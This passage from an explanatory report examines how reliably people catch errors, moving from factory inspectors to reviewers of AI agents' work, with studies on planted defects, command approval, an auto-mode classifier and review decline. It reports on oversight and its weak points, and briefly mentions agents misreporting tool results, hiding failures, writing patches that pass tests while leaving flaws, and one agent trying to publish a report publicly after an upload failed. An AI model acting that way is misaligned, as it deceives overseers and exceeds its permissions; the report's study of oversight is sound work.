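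The checklist had only a limited effect, although Fosshage had planned the experiment assuming it would raise detection from 50 to 90 percent. The kind of error mattered much more. Observers found 62 percent of the errors overall, but they found 99 percent of the pieces placed in the wrong order and only 31 percent of those with the wrong markings.

The results for the first model, Pattern A, are more favourable to the checklist than Fosshage's overall conclusion. Each row of the table covers six people.

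| When observers watched Pattern A | All errors found | Wrong markings found |
|---|---|---|
| First, without the checklist | 50% | 0 of 18 |
| First, with the checklist | 69% | 6 of 18 |
| Second, with the checklist | 67% | 7 of 18 |
| Second, without it, after using it for the other model | 64% | 4 of 18 |

The people in the top row, the only ones who had not yet seen the checklist, found none of the wrong markings. The others may have learned from the checklist that markings mattered and remembered this after it was gone, but they still missed more than two-thirds of the wrong markings. The groups did not differ reliably on the other model, Pattern B, so the checklist's apparent benefit could be partly luck.

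Fosshage described this as the first known experiment on such an aid in quality assurance. It tested one checklist with beginners who had to notice errors while someone else worked, and the results don't include a false-alarm rate. A checklist might help more when an inspector can pick up a finished part and tick off each feature. Even so, a factory shouldn't assume that adding a checklist makes a second person's check reliable.

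The table below compares the remedies whose effects researchers have measured. A dash means that there is no result for false alarms.

| Remedy | What it mainly affects | Measured result | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster feedback (Drury and Addison) | Sensitivity, and possibly effort | Misses halved | — |
| Guide to common mistakes (Martinek) | Judgement | No significant change in targets found | Fewer |
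| Cues and feedback in training (Embrey) | Mostly criterion | No consistent gain in sensitivity | Fewer in some conditions |
| Structured search training (Powers and others) | Search | More targets found | More |
| Watching an expert's scanning pattern (Mehta and others) | Search | Better detection | — |
| Knowing the type of defect (Sheehan and Drury) | Search and judgement | Higher d′ with five inspectors | — |
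| Feedforward, feedback or both (Zunzanyika and Drury) | Search and judgement | Differences no larger than the gain from practice | — |
| Changes to equipment and procedure at a circuit-board factory | Search and visibility | Fewer defects reached customers | — |
| Checklist for observers (Fosshage) | Attention to listed errors | 50% to about 67% on one model, no clear gain on the other | — |

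## How well do people catch errors made by machines and software?

In recent experiments, people caught between 14 and 54 percent of the errors that researchers knew were in an AI agent's work, depending on the task. Studies of developers on the job mostly measure how much they review rather than what share of the errors they catch.

### Checking a machine inspector

When a machine does the searching, people move from active inspection to passive supervision, according to See and colleagues, who expect this to make lapses of attention more of a problem. In baggage screening, software can help with the search and leave the final decision to the screener, so errors of judgement matter more.

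Sandia National Laboratories plans to use AI to help inspect the ceramic parts it produces for nuclear weapons. Its operators now look for subtle defects through a microscope, a job that takes one to two years to learn. Sandia's *AI's eyes to help with component inspections* describes a system, planned for autumn 2026, that scans parts and highlights possible defects on a screen. It will also scan the ceramic blocks from which Sandia makes the parts, since rejecting a bad block early saves the cost of machining it. Jesse Adamczyk, the engineer in charge, says operators will check whether the highlighted defects are real and catch any the AI misses. He expects operators and AI together to do better than either alone, but the article gives no detection or false-alarm rates for operators, the AI, or the two combined.

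Confirming highlighted defects is very different from finding the ones the AI missed. Suppose 100 of 10,000 parts are defective, the AI highlights 90 of them along with 198 good parts, and the operator confirms 90 percent of the highlighted defects.

| What the operator does | Defects caught |
|---|---|
| Inspects every part without AI, with a hit rate of 80% | 80 |
| Judges only the highlighted parts | 81 |
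| Also inspects the other parts, catching 30% of the AI's misses | 84 |
| Also inspects the other parts, catching 80% of the AI's misses | 89 |

An operator who judges only the highlighted parts can dismiss a real defect but can't catch one that the AI missed, so the number of defects caught falls from 90 to 81. The operator can also clear most of the 198 good parts that the AI highlighted, which is the benefit of this step.

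To find the other ten defects, the operator has to inspect 9,712 parts, only about one in a thousand of them defective. People tend to miss a larger share of defects when defects are that rare, and the ones the AI missed may be hard for people to see too. An operator who inspects every part as carefully as before also saves no time, and saving time was much of the reason for buying the system.

Research comparing people, machines and combinations of the two has had mixed results. In Drury and Sinclair's 1983 study of jet engine roller bearings, cited by See and colleagues, neither unaided inspectors nor a fully automatic system was effective. Hou, Lin and Drury found in 1993 that combinations of people, sensors and computers usually did better than any one of them alone. But *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of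 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

A person and a machine can do well together even if the person rarely corrects the machine's errors. In the Swedish breast-screening study mentioned earlier, one radiologist with an AI system found more cancers than two radiologists did, but we can't tell from that result whether the radiologist caught many of the cancers the AI missed or very few. To find out, researchers would have to count how often the radiologist was right in the cases the AI got wrong.

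People sometimes accept a machine's output instead of looking for evidence themselves, which psychologists call automation bias. Feeling accountable for the result may reduce it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites a 1996 experiment by Mosier and others in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias.

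### Reviewing software

Programmers adopted formal inspection long before AI could write code. *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) describes the method that IBM used. About four people, including the program's designer, its coder and a tester, first study the material on their own, along with lists of the errors that recent inspections found most often. They then meet, and one of them explains all of the program's logic while the others look for errors, which they record but leave to be fixed later. Fagan recommended sessions of no more than two hours, because most teams found fewer errors after that.

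Fagan reports that inspections found 82 percent of the known errors, or roughly 170 out of 200, in a program of 4,439 statements at the insurance company Aetna. Two programmers wrote the program, and teams of three to five people inspected the design and then the code. The two inspections found 38 errors per thousand statements, and testing found another 8. Acceptance testing and six months of use revealed no more.

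This rate is close to the 80 percent rule of thumb for factories, but it comes from two rounds of inspection by a team, not one person looking once. It is also an upper limit, because nobody had planted the errors and the total leaves out any that everyone missed. If four more errors per thousand statements had gone unnoticed, the rate would have been 76 percent. Fagan doesn't report how often the teams flagged correct code as wrong.

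The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which builds spacecraft for NASA, adopted Fagan's method in 1987. *An Analysis of Defect Densities Found During Software Inspections* (Kelly, Sherif and Hops, 1990) reports on 203 inspections there, mostly of requirements, designs and test plans. An average inspection covered 35 pages and found about 4 major and 13 minor defects. It took 28 hours of staff time, including fixing the defects.

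Teams inspecting code found about three times as many defects per page as single reviewers. The single reviewers reviewed only new code, while much of the teams' code was reused. New code probably has more defects, so the teams' real advantage may have been larger.

Kelly and colleagues also reported that teams found fewer defects per page when they covered more pages in a meeting. Reviewers may miss more when they hurry, as factory inspectors do, but teams can also move faster through documents that have fewer defects. The researchers didn't know how many defects each document contained, so they could not tell these explanations apart or calculate a detection rate.

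### Finding errors that an AI agent made

Researchers can avoid this problem by planting the errors themselves. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) did this with 36 people who knew at least basic Python, a programming language. Each person used a coding agent on six short tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had an obvious defect that made the automatic checks fail in two, and had a hidden defect that the checks missed in two. The instructions warned everyone that the checks covered only basic functions.

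Participants fixed 39 percent of the hidden defects for which the researchers had results (28 of 71). The rate ranged from 8 percent on one task to 75 percent on another, so a different choice of defects could have produced a very different average. The main results don't include a false-alarm rate for the tasks in which the code was correct.

One task was to add up a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not reveal the error, but a participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would see that the balance was not zero.

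Most participants did check the code in some way. In 65 of the 71 tasks they did more than run the compulsory checks, but often they only reran an example or asked the agent to check its own work. The 43 failures break down as follows:

| What went wrong | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The participant never produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 34 |
| The participant produced such evidence but did not see what it meant | 5 |
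| The participant recognised the defect but did not manage to fix it | 4 |

About four-fifths of the failures therefore resemble failures of search, which is similar to the share the FAA found when airline inspectors looked for cracks in test panels. A programmer can read every line and still not think of the case in which the code fails, so this kind of search depends more on imagination than on where the programmer looks.

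The participants' confidence was a poor indicator of these failures. In 34 of the 43 tasks, they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. The time they spent was a better indicator. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, although finding and fixing a defect also takes time. The seven participants who called themselves advanced programmers fixed 57 percent of the hidden defects, and the six beginners fixed 17 percent. People who often used AI agents did no better than people who rarely did.

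After three tasks, participants saw how well their solutions had performed. The share of hidden defects they fixed then rose from 28 percent to 51 percent. This fits the earlier evidence that feedback helps inspectors, but the participants had also had more practice by then, and one said the results had made them suspect a trap.

An obvious failure may also have made people more careful for a short time. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after an obvious one, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence. If the effect is real, people will have little reason to stay careful when they review an agent that is usually right.

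Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested how well people judge an agent's answers rather than its code. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company, using Magentic-UI, an agent that carries out web tasks and shows its steps as text and screenshots.

In the first study, participants gave the agent tasks and checked its work. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. In six of the 12 attempts, the agent guessed the youth price because it could not find it, and only three of those six participants noticed. In another task, a participant believed an entry in the agent's log that three items had been put in a shopping basket, but the basket held only two.

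A log can mislead the reviewer in this way whenever the agent's description differs from what it did. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) reports that this mismatch was the most common kind of agent error in its preliminary study. In one case, the agent listed a click on July 4 as the start date of a trip, but the screenshot showed July 9. Some participants overlooked where an error first occurred because the agent carried on and they expected it to correct itself later.

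In the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues showed people an agent's finished tasks with one of three summaries: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a written explanation with links to the evidence, or a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants recognized 39 percent of the wrong answers as wrong with the flowchart, 52 percent with the explanation and 65 percent with the list. They failed to accept 8, 17 and 0 percent of the right answers, respectively. Each summary came with different tasks, so the summaries may not have caused these differences. Participants who accepted wrong answers often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

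The third study was a fairer comparison. Each participant judged four answers with the ordinary display and four with a new one, which built the list of requirements and assumptions into the agent's log. Half of the answers were wrong. The published averages imply these results:

| | Ordinary display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 (54%) | 13 of 24 (54%) |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 (8%) | 0 of 24 (0%) |
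| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

With the new display, people caught errors faster but didn't catch more of them, and they were more confident when they were wrong. One possible reason is that the display repeated the agent's mistakes. If the agent wrongly logged that it had met a requirement, the display showed a green tick beside that requirement.

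With the ordinary display, the reviewers' d′ is about 1.5, close to the 1.4 for the nuclear weapons inspectors in See's study. But the weapons inspectors readily rejected good items, while these reviewers leaned towards accepting answers, with a *c* of about +0.6. The comparison is rough, since two fewer false alarms would have changed d′ considerably.

The test conditions probably helped these reviewers. Half of the answers were wrong, and many participants redid parts of the task themselves in a browser. Several said they would not make that effort in everyday life.

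### One dangerous command

The largest of these experiments had the lowest detection rate. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, can ask its user to approve each command before running it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study of 1,053 paid testers who used the agent in a test environment. Once per session, the researchers replaced the text of an approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused it.

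The testers blocked about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but about 5 percent of those that came after 50 or more requests. Fatigue could explain the drop, and so could experience, because each earlier request gave them more reason to expect the next one to be safe.

Anthropic ran the study to support a change to its product, a classifier called auto mode that approves or blocks commands in place of the user. The classifier blocked 937 (89 percent) of the same 1,053 commands. Testers had less to lose than people working on their own code, which may have made them careless. They knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands.

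Anthropic's counts also show that the testers would have added little to the classifier. They did worst on the commands the classifier missed, where a second check would have been most useful, blocking only 6 of the 116, or about 5 percent. If their verdicts had been independent of the classifier's, they would have blocked about 16. Using both would have raised the share of commands blocked from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

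The classifier also makes both kinds of error. In an earlier test reported in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, it missed 17 percent of 52 dangerous actions that Claude had attempted in real use and blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions. Anthropic warned there that someone who already reviewed every action carefully might be worse off using the classifier.

The table puts the experiments on AI output beside Fagan's early result. A dash means that the main results include no false-alarm rate.

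| Study | Reviewers | Known errors | Share caught | Good output rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fagan: inspections of one program | Teams of 3 to 5 | About 200, none planted | 82% | — |
| Dissanayake and colleagues: hidden defects in code | 36 | 71 | 39% (fixed) | — |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues: answers with three summaries | 12 | 69 | 52% | 8% |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues: answers with two displays | 12 | 48 | 54% | 4% |
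| Anthropic: dangerous commands | 1,053 | 1,053 | 14% | — |

The results differ because both the tasks and the reviewers differed. A tester judged a command in the middle of other work, while people judging Magentic-UI's answers had about five minutes and no other task. None of the experiments on AI output tested professional reviewers on large changes to their own company's code, so they don't provide a detection rate for that job.

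### What approvals and interruptions can show

Companies that sell agents can see how often users approve, reject or interrupt an agent's actions. According to Anthropic's August 2026 figures, people in ordinary use approved 97 percent of Claude Code's permission requests but rejected 39 percent of the plans it presented for approval.

A high approval rate doesn't measure how often users miss dangerous commands, because most commands are harmless and a careful user would approve them. If 5 out of 1,000 commands are dangerous and a user rejects 30, those 30 could include all 5 or none. The rejected plans are just as hard to interpret, since a user who wants something else may turn down a sound plan.

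If the testers in the experiment refused harmless commands about 3 percent of the time, the rate at which ordinary users refuse requests, their d′ would be about 0.8. That would mean they were poor at telling dangerous commands from safe ones, not just reluctant to refuse. This is weak evidence, though, because it combines two different groups of people, and anyone who approves commands without reading them will also have a low d′.

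Many users had stopped approving each command. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that approved some commands automatically, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow nearly any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skipped permission requests.

Experienced Claude Code users approve fewer actions individually than new users but interrupt the agent more often. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, February 2026) reports that new users interrupted it in 5 percent of turns and experienced users in about 9 percent. Experienced users may be letting the agent work and stepping in when something looks wrong, which could be a better use of their attention than approving every step. But users may also interrupt because they changed their minds, and the data don't show how many errors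 passed without an interruption.

Anthropic also compared sessions that its safety system had flagged for review. A seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions where users approved actions manually and in 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This comparison comes closer to measuring escapes, but users chose their own mode, and those doing riskier work may have preferred manual approval. Another limitation is that an AI model rated how harmful each action was.

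### Why a low revert rate doesn't show that reviewers catch errors

At most software companies, a programmer proposes a change in a pull request, which a colleague can review before anyone merges it into the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had set a goal of doubling output with AI. The data include 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, AI was writing about 90 percent of new pull requests.

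The company reached its goal after ten months. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21 to 44 a month, and each reviewer's load roughly doubled. Review changed considerably:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

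People commented on a much smaller share of pull requests than before, but on more in total, because the number of pull requests tripled. The typical reviewer commented on about three a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers may read a change carefully and still approve it without comment, so these figures don't show how closely anyone looked.

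Developers can undo a merged change by reverting it. The share of pull requests that were reverts did not rise, and even fell slightly. It would be easy to conclude that reviewers, human or automated, were catching errors as well as before. But the revert rate counts only errors that got past review, and of those only the ones that somebody noticed and chose to undo. Imagine two companies that each merge 1,000 changes, after fixing the defects that reviewers find:

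| | Careful reviewers | Hurried reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that were defective when proposed | 100 | 100 |
| Defects caught in review | 80 | 40 |
| Defects merged | 20 | 60 |
| Merged defects that lead to a revert | 1 in 4 | 1 in 12 |
| Reverts | 5 | 5 |

Both companies revert 0.5 percent of their changes, although one catches twice as many defects in review. The revert rate could also stay level if the AI makes fewer errors than the people it replaced but reviewers catch a smaller share of its errors.

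Developers often repair a defect with a new change instead of reverting the old one. He and colleagues estimate that bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times with heavy AI use, while all pull requests per developer grew 1.8 times. They could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old defects or new ones. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. He and colleagues conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but warn that these measures miss defects, incidents and code that will be hard to maintain.

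Bodkin and colleagues found a similar decline in review at leading open-source AI projects, where output rose while people wrote fewer review comments per line of code. Comments per line were far lower for accounts that run fleets of automated agents. Fewer comments could mean cleaner code or less attention, and only counting the remaining errors could show which. A software company could estimate their number by rechecking samples of its approved changes, as the glassworks in Drury and Addison's study did with its tubes.

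## Can human review be the last safeguard against agent errors?

Human review can catch a useful share of an agent's errors, but some will get through. A company that can tolerate a few errors needs to know how many to expect. If even one error would be intolerable, reviewers working alone would have to be more reliable than people are thought to be even at very simple checks.

### How many errors get through?

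If an agent does *N* tasks, makes an error in a share *p* of them, and reviewers have a hit rate of *H*, the expected number of escapes is

*N* × *p* × (1 − *H*).

The table gives three illustrative cases.

| Case | Tasks | Tasks with an error | Hit rate | Escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 1,000 | 5% | 80% | 10 |
| Safer agent, weaker review | 1,000 | 0.5% | 50% | 2.5 |
| Safer agent, ten times the work | 10,000 | 0.5% | 50% | 25 |

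Reviewers might miss half of the safer agent's errors, instead of a fifth, because errors have become rare. The number of errors that escape review would still fall by three-quarters, because the agent makes only 5 errors instead of 50. That gain disappears if the company gives the agent four times as much work, and at ten times the volume, more errors escape than before.

At the original volume, the safer agent would be an improvement even without review, because it makes fewer errors than reviewers used to miss. A smaller improvement is riskier. An agent with half the original error rate would make 25 errors in 1,000 tasks, and reviewers would have to catch more than 60 percent of them to miss fewer than 10.

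More work can also lower the hit rate if the company doesn't hire more reviewers. If the reviewers rushed and caught only 20 percent of errors in the third case, they would miss 40.

The formula counts a misspelt comment and a deleted database as one error each. A company should therefore apply it separately to each kind of error and weight the results by how much harm each kind does.

### When one escape is too many

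Suppose any of the 50 errors in the third case could do irreparable harm, and the company will accept a 1 percent chance that at least one gets through. Reviewers could then miss only about one error in 5,000. The last column of the table gives the number of planted errors a reviewer would have to catch, without a miss, to show with 95 percent confidence that their hit rate is high enough.

| Hit rate | Expected escapes from 50 errors | Chance of at least one escape | Planted errors needed |
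|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25 | Almost certain | 5 |
| 80% | 10 | Almost certain | 14 |
| 99% | 0.5 | 39% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 0.05 | 5% | 2,995 |
| 99.98% | 0.01 | 1% | About 15,000 |

Swain and Guttmann's minimum error rate for very simple accept-or-reject checks corresponds to a hit rate of 99.9 percent. Even that hit rate would leave a 5 percent chance of an error getting through. In the recent experiments on agents' work, people caught only 14 to 54 percent of errors.

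Adding reviewers would help if their misses were independent. Six reviewers who each caught 80 percent of errors would then be enough, or 13 who each caught 50 percent. But if one error in 1,000 looked correct to everyone, the chance of at least one error getting through would not fall below about 5 percent, however many people checked.

The company would also struggle to prove that its reviewers were good enough. Few companies could plant 15,000 realistic errors, and the result would apply only to the kinds of error they thought to plant.

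### What carries over from factories?

Several causes of missed defects also apply to reviewing agents' work. Errors become rarer as agents improve, which gives reviewers less reason to expect one. Agents produce work faster than people can read it, so reviewers are short of time. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) adds that a reviewer may have to follow the agent's reasoning, plans, tool use and output together, which makes the work complicated to inspect. Reviewers who have the same training or read the same summary by the agent are also likely to miss the same errors.

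Unlike many factory inspectors, reviewers can often test an agent's work, for example by giving a program a case with a known answer or comparing a total with the original invoices. But passing a test can make bad work more convincing. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had two AI models write patches for six serious security flaws. The models often closed only some of the routes an attacker could use, or added code that passed the tests but left the underlying cause in place. Some patches also changed how the software behaved in other ways.

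Mitchell and colleagues describe experienced developers who assume that code is correct if it passes its tests and that an agent will do what its plan says. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a general plan can't catch a mistake in the details of a later command. Asking the agent what it did may not reveal the mistake either, because agents sometimes misreport what a tool returned or hide a failure.

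Unlike a physical part, an agent can also give the reviewer reasons to accept its work. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes two experiments. In one, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system, and their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong. In the other, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for imaginary patients. They did worse when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation. Reviewers may therefore do better if they form their own view before reading the agent's account.

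Another difference is that the reviewer may not know enough to judge the work. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of an experienced programmer who uses an agent to write code in an unfamiliar language. Even reviewers who start with the right knowledge may lose it. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that automation takes away the practice operators need to step in when it fails. Factory inspectors keep practising inspection, but someone who delegates all their programming gets little practice at the work they have to judge. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies that found a loss of skill or critical thinking among people who used AI, though much of this evidence is early and comes from tasks other than overseeing agents.

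### Essential safeguard or false assurance?

*Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* (Levitina, 2024) calls human oversight a fundamental safeguard against inappropriate judgements that machines make about people. Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents need human oversight for practical reasons. Developers build agents to handle situations that nobody specified in advance, so they can't list everything that might go wrong, and testing long sequences of actions is expensive. Some errors will appear only when the agent is in use. If their effects are harmful or irreversible, someone needs to be able to step in before the agent acts.

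Human review can also do more than catch errors. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues note that users bring their own preferences, expertise and knowledge of the situation. An agent might book a flight without making a mistake and still choose one the traveller wouldn't accept. Asking for approval is then a way to find out what the user wants, which is useful even if the user misses many hidden errors.

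Ben Green of the University of Michigan argues against relying on human approval. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he argues that such policies assume, without examination, that people can oversee algorithms effectively. In an article quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *The False Comfort of Human Oversight as an Antidote to A.I. Harm* (2021), he warned policymakers and companies against presenting even "meaningful" human involvement as an antidote to the harm algorithms do.

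EDPS gives several examples of human oversight that was mostly nominal. IBM's Watson for Oncology sometimes recommended unsafe cancer treatments. Its providers relied on doctors to catch the errors, but many doctors lacked the time, the tools or the understanding of the system to do so. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, officials were supposed to check automated demands to repay welfare benefits, but many sent them out without a proper review because managers set targets for the number of notices. In Poland, employment advisers could override an algorithm that sorted job seekers into categories, but some managers discouraged or forbade it.

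These examples involve systems that made or recommended decisions about people, not agents that carry out long tasks, but they show that a reviewer with the formal power to say no may be unable or unwilling to use it.

Approval can also put the blame on the wrong person. In the third case in the first table, reviewers approved 25 bad pieces of work, and the records would show who approved each one. Yet the company should have expected those misses, given its reviewers' hit rate. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that a company can't meaningfully trace responsibility to a manager who neither understands the system nor can change it. The same applies to a reviewer who has ten seconds to approve a command.

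The two sides reach different conclusions, but neither claims that a person's presence is enough. Levitina thinks European law pays too little attention to the quality of oversight, and Mitchell and colleagues think today's agents weaken the abilities that overseers need.

The disagreement is mainly about how companies behave once they have a reviewer. If nothing else changes, a reviewer who catches half of the errors halves the escapes. But EDPS warns that organisations may test a system less thoroughly when they expect people to catch its faults. Suppose an agent would have an error rate of *p* without review, and having reviewers leads the company to accept an agent with a higher rate, *p*′. The company ends up with more escapes if

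*p*′ × (1 − *H*) > *p*.

If reviewers catch 50 percent of errors, the agent's error rate would have to double to cancel the benefit of review. At the 13.6 percent hit rate that Anthropic measured for dangerous commands, an increase of about 16 percent would be enough. Adding weak review to a well-tested agent is therefore safe, but having weak review is a poor reason to use a badly tested agent.

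Poor review could also make later agents worse. Developers often train AI models on people's reactions to the models' output. Mitchell and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which an error that a tired reviewer approved could enter the training data as an example of good work.

### What laws and official guidance require

The EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. According to Mitchell and colleagues, this includes being able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's output, and override or disregard it. Overseers must also stay alert to automation bias. Mitchell and colleagues object that such rules barely address whether people can realistically do all this for every decision. The Act does not set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch.

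The high-risk rules are not yet in force. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, explains that lawmakers postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. By October 2026, European standards bodies had published one standard for the Act, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. Companies that follow these standards will be presumed to comply, so the standards could still make measurement a normal part of oversight. Many agents, including those that write ordinary office software, will probably fall outside the high-risk rules.

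Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that United Kingdom law used to prohibit software from making important decisions about people by itself, with narrow exceptions. Since 5 February 2026, the law has generally allowed such decisions with safeguards, including the right to ask for a person to review the decision.

In *What are the ADM safeguards?*, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, warns that human review must not be "tokenistic". It says reviewers should assess the decision properly and be able to influence it. A reviewer could meet both conditions and still miss most errors.

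The British rules also give companies a reason to overstate what their reviewers do, because a decision with meaningful human involvement does not count as solely automated. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that employers and others who met the ICO to discuss recruitment said that ensuring and demonstrating genuine involvement was a key challenge. Reviewers' results on tests with known errors would be better evidence of genuine involvement than their signatures.

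EDPS recommends such tests in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026). It advises EU institutions to:

- set performance indicators for oversight, such as the error detection rate and how often people override the system;
- regularly insert simulated anomalies, where this harms nobody, and record how accurately and quickly operators respond;
- test how well operators decide without the system;
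- audit a fixed share of past decisions, for example 10 percent, including different kinds of outcome;
- limit each operator's workload per shift, and give them no other tasks while they review.

EDPS also wants more than one person to independently check decisions with serious effects. After a failure, it wants organisations to look for the underlying cause instead of a scapegoat. If a system needs frequent intervention to work properly, EDPS advises against using it until it is fixed.

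The checklist is voluntary, and EDPS describes it as a tool for self-assessment, not formal compliance. Its indicators don't include a false-alarm rate. The number of overrides can't replace that rate, because it combines errors caught with good decisions wrongly rejected. Still, the checklist is much closer than the AI Act's general duties to how a careful factory tests its inspectors.

### Designing review around its limits

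A company can start by planting errors and measuring how many its reviewers catch. Some should be plausible, such as a patch that passes its tests without fixing the flaw. The company also has to make sure that an approved error does no damage. In Anthropic's experiment, the dangerous command never ran, even if a reviewer approved it. As in factories, planting many errors makes them more common than usual, so the test may overstate the reviewers' accuracy.

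Automated checks need the same kind of test. Anthropic had the AI safety company Apollo Research attack its auto mode classifier, then used the successful attacks to improve it. On a separate set of attacks that Anthropic never saw, the improved classifier caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2 percent of those it had caught. A company that retrains its reviewers could likewise hold back some errors for the next test, so that the test doesn't just measure how well they remember the last one.

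Reviewers should spend most of their time on actions that are hard to undo. Suppose a company has ten hours to review 1,000 actions, 20 of which are irreversible. If it divides the time equally, each action gets 36 seconds. It could instead spend 15 minutes on each irreversible action and still have 18 seconds for each of the others. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) recommends a similar approach, in which the system limits what an agent can do without extra authorisation and directs people's attention to decisions with greater potential impact.

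Someone first has to identify which actions are irreversible, and those actions can look routine. At Anthropic, an agent that failed to upload a report to an internal drive tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. A classifier blocked the attempt, but a rule based only on the type of command could have let it through, because uploading a file is normally harmless. Making fewer actions irreversible is safer still, for example by keeping backups and not giving agents permission to publish anything.

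Some users already divide their attention this way. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who lets the classifier handle approvals for all his own coding, but when an agent reviews other people's code on his behalf, he checks each review himself. Anthropic still recommends that people review an agent's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

A company should report false alarms along with the errors its reviewers catch. Suppose reviewers catch half of the errors and reject 5 percent of good work. With the safer agent in the first table, they would reject two or three bad pieces of work and about 50 good ones per 1,000 tasks. Only about one rejection in 20 would be right, so colleagues might learn to ignore the reviewers' rejections.

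The same applies to software that blocks actions. At Gusto, an Anthropic customer, about 10 percent of sessions include a blocked action. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful, but doesn't say how many of the blocked actions were harmless.

### Checks that fail for different reasons

A second check is most useful if it catches the errors that reviewers miss. In the third case in the first table, reviewers miss 25 of the agent's 50 errors. Suppose the company adds an automated check that misses 10 of the 50. If reviewers catch all 10 of those, no errors will go undetected. If the two sets of misses are unrelated, about 5 errors will go undetected. If reviewers also miss all 10, then 10 will.

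Mathematical proofs and tired reviewers fail for very different reasons. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes work with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Proofs like these used to take experts years, which made them impractical for most software.

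The proofs build on fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. A fuzz test can try only some possible inputs, while a proof covers every input within its stated limits. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 test programs and all inputs under 64 megabytes.

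When an AI writes a proof that its code is correct, nobody has to trust the AI, because a small program called a proof checker verifies every step and rejects the proof if any step is invalid. The checker doesn't get tired or come to expect that the next proof will be fine. For this reason, the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, would much rather have AI prove its code correct than have people review it.

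But a proof covers only the property someone chose to prove. Someone could have proved that the billing code in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues never crashes, even though it ignored refunds. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls such errors logic bugs, in which software breaks the unstated rules for how it should work. They rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect.

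A company could prove that refunds reduce the balance, but someone would first have to write that rule down. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a company that sells software verification, argue in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that the difficult part is now the specification, which states exactly what the software should do, and the model of the system it runs on. A mistake in either can undermine every proof that depends on it. People still have to check the specification, but if it is short and seldom changes, they can spend hours on it instead of seconds on each of thousands of approvals.
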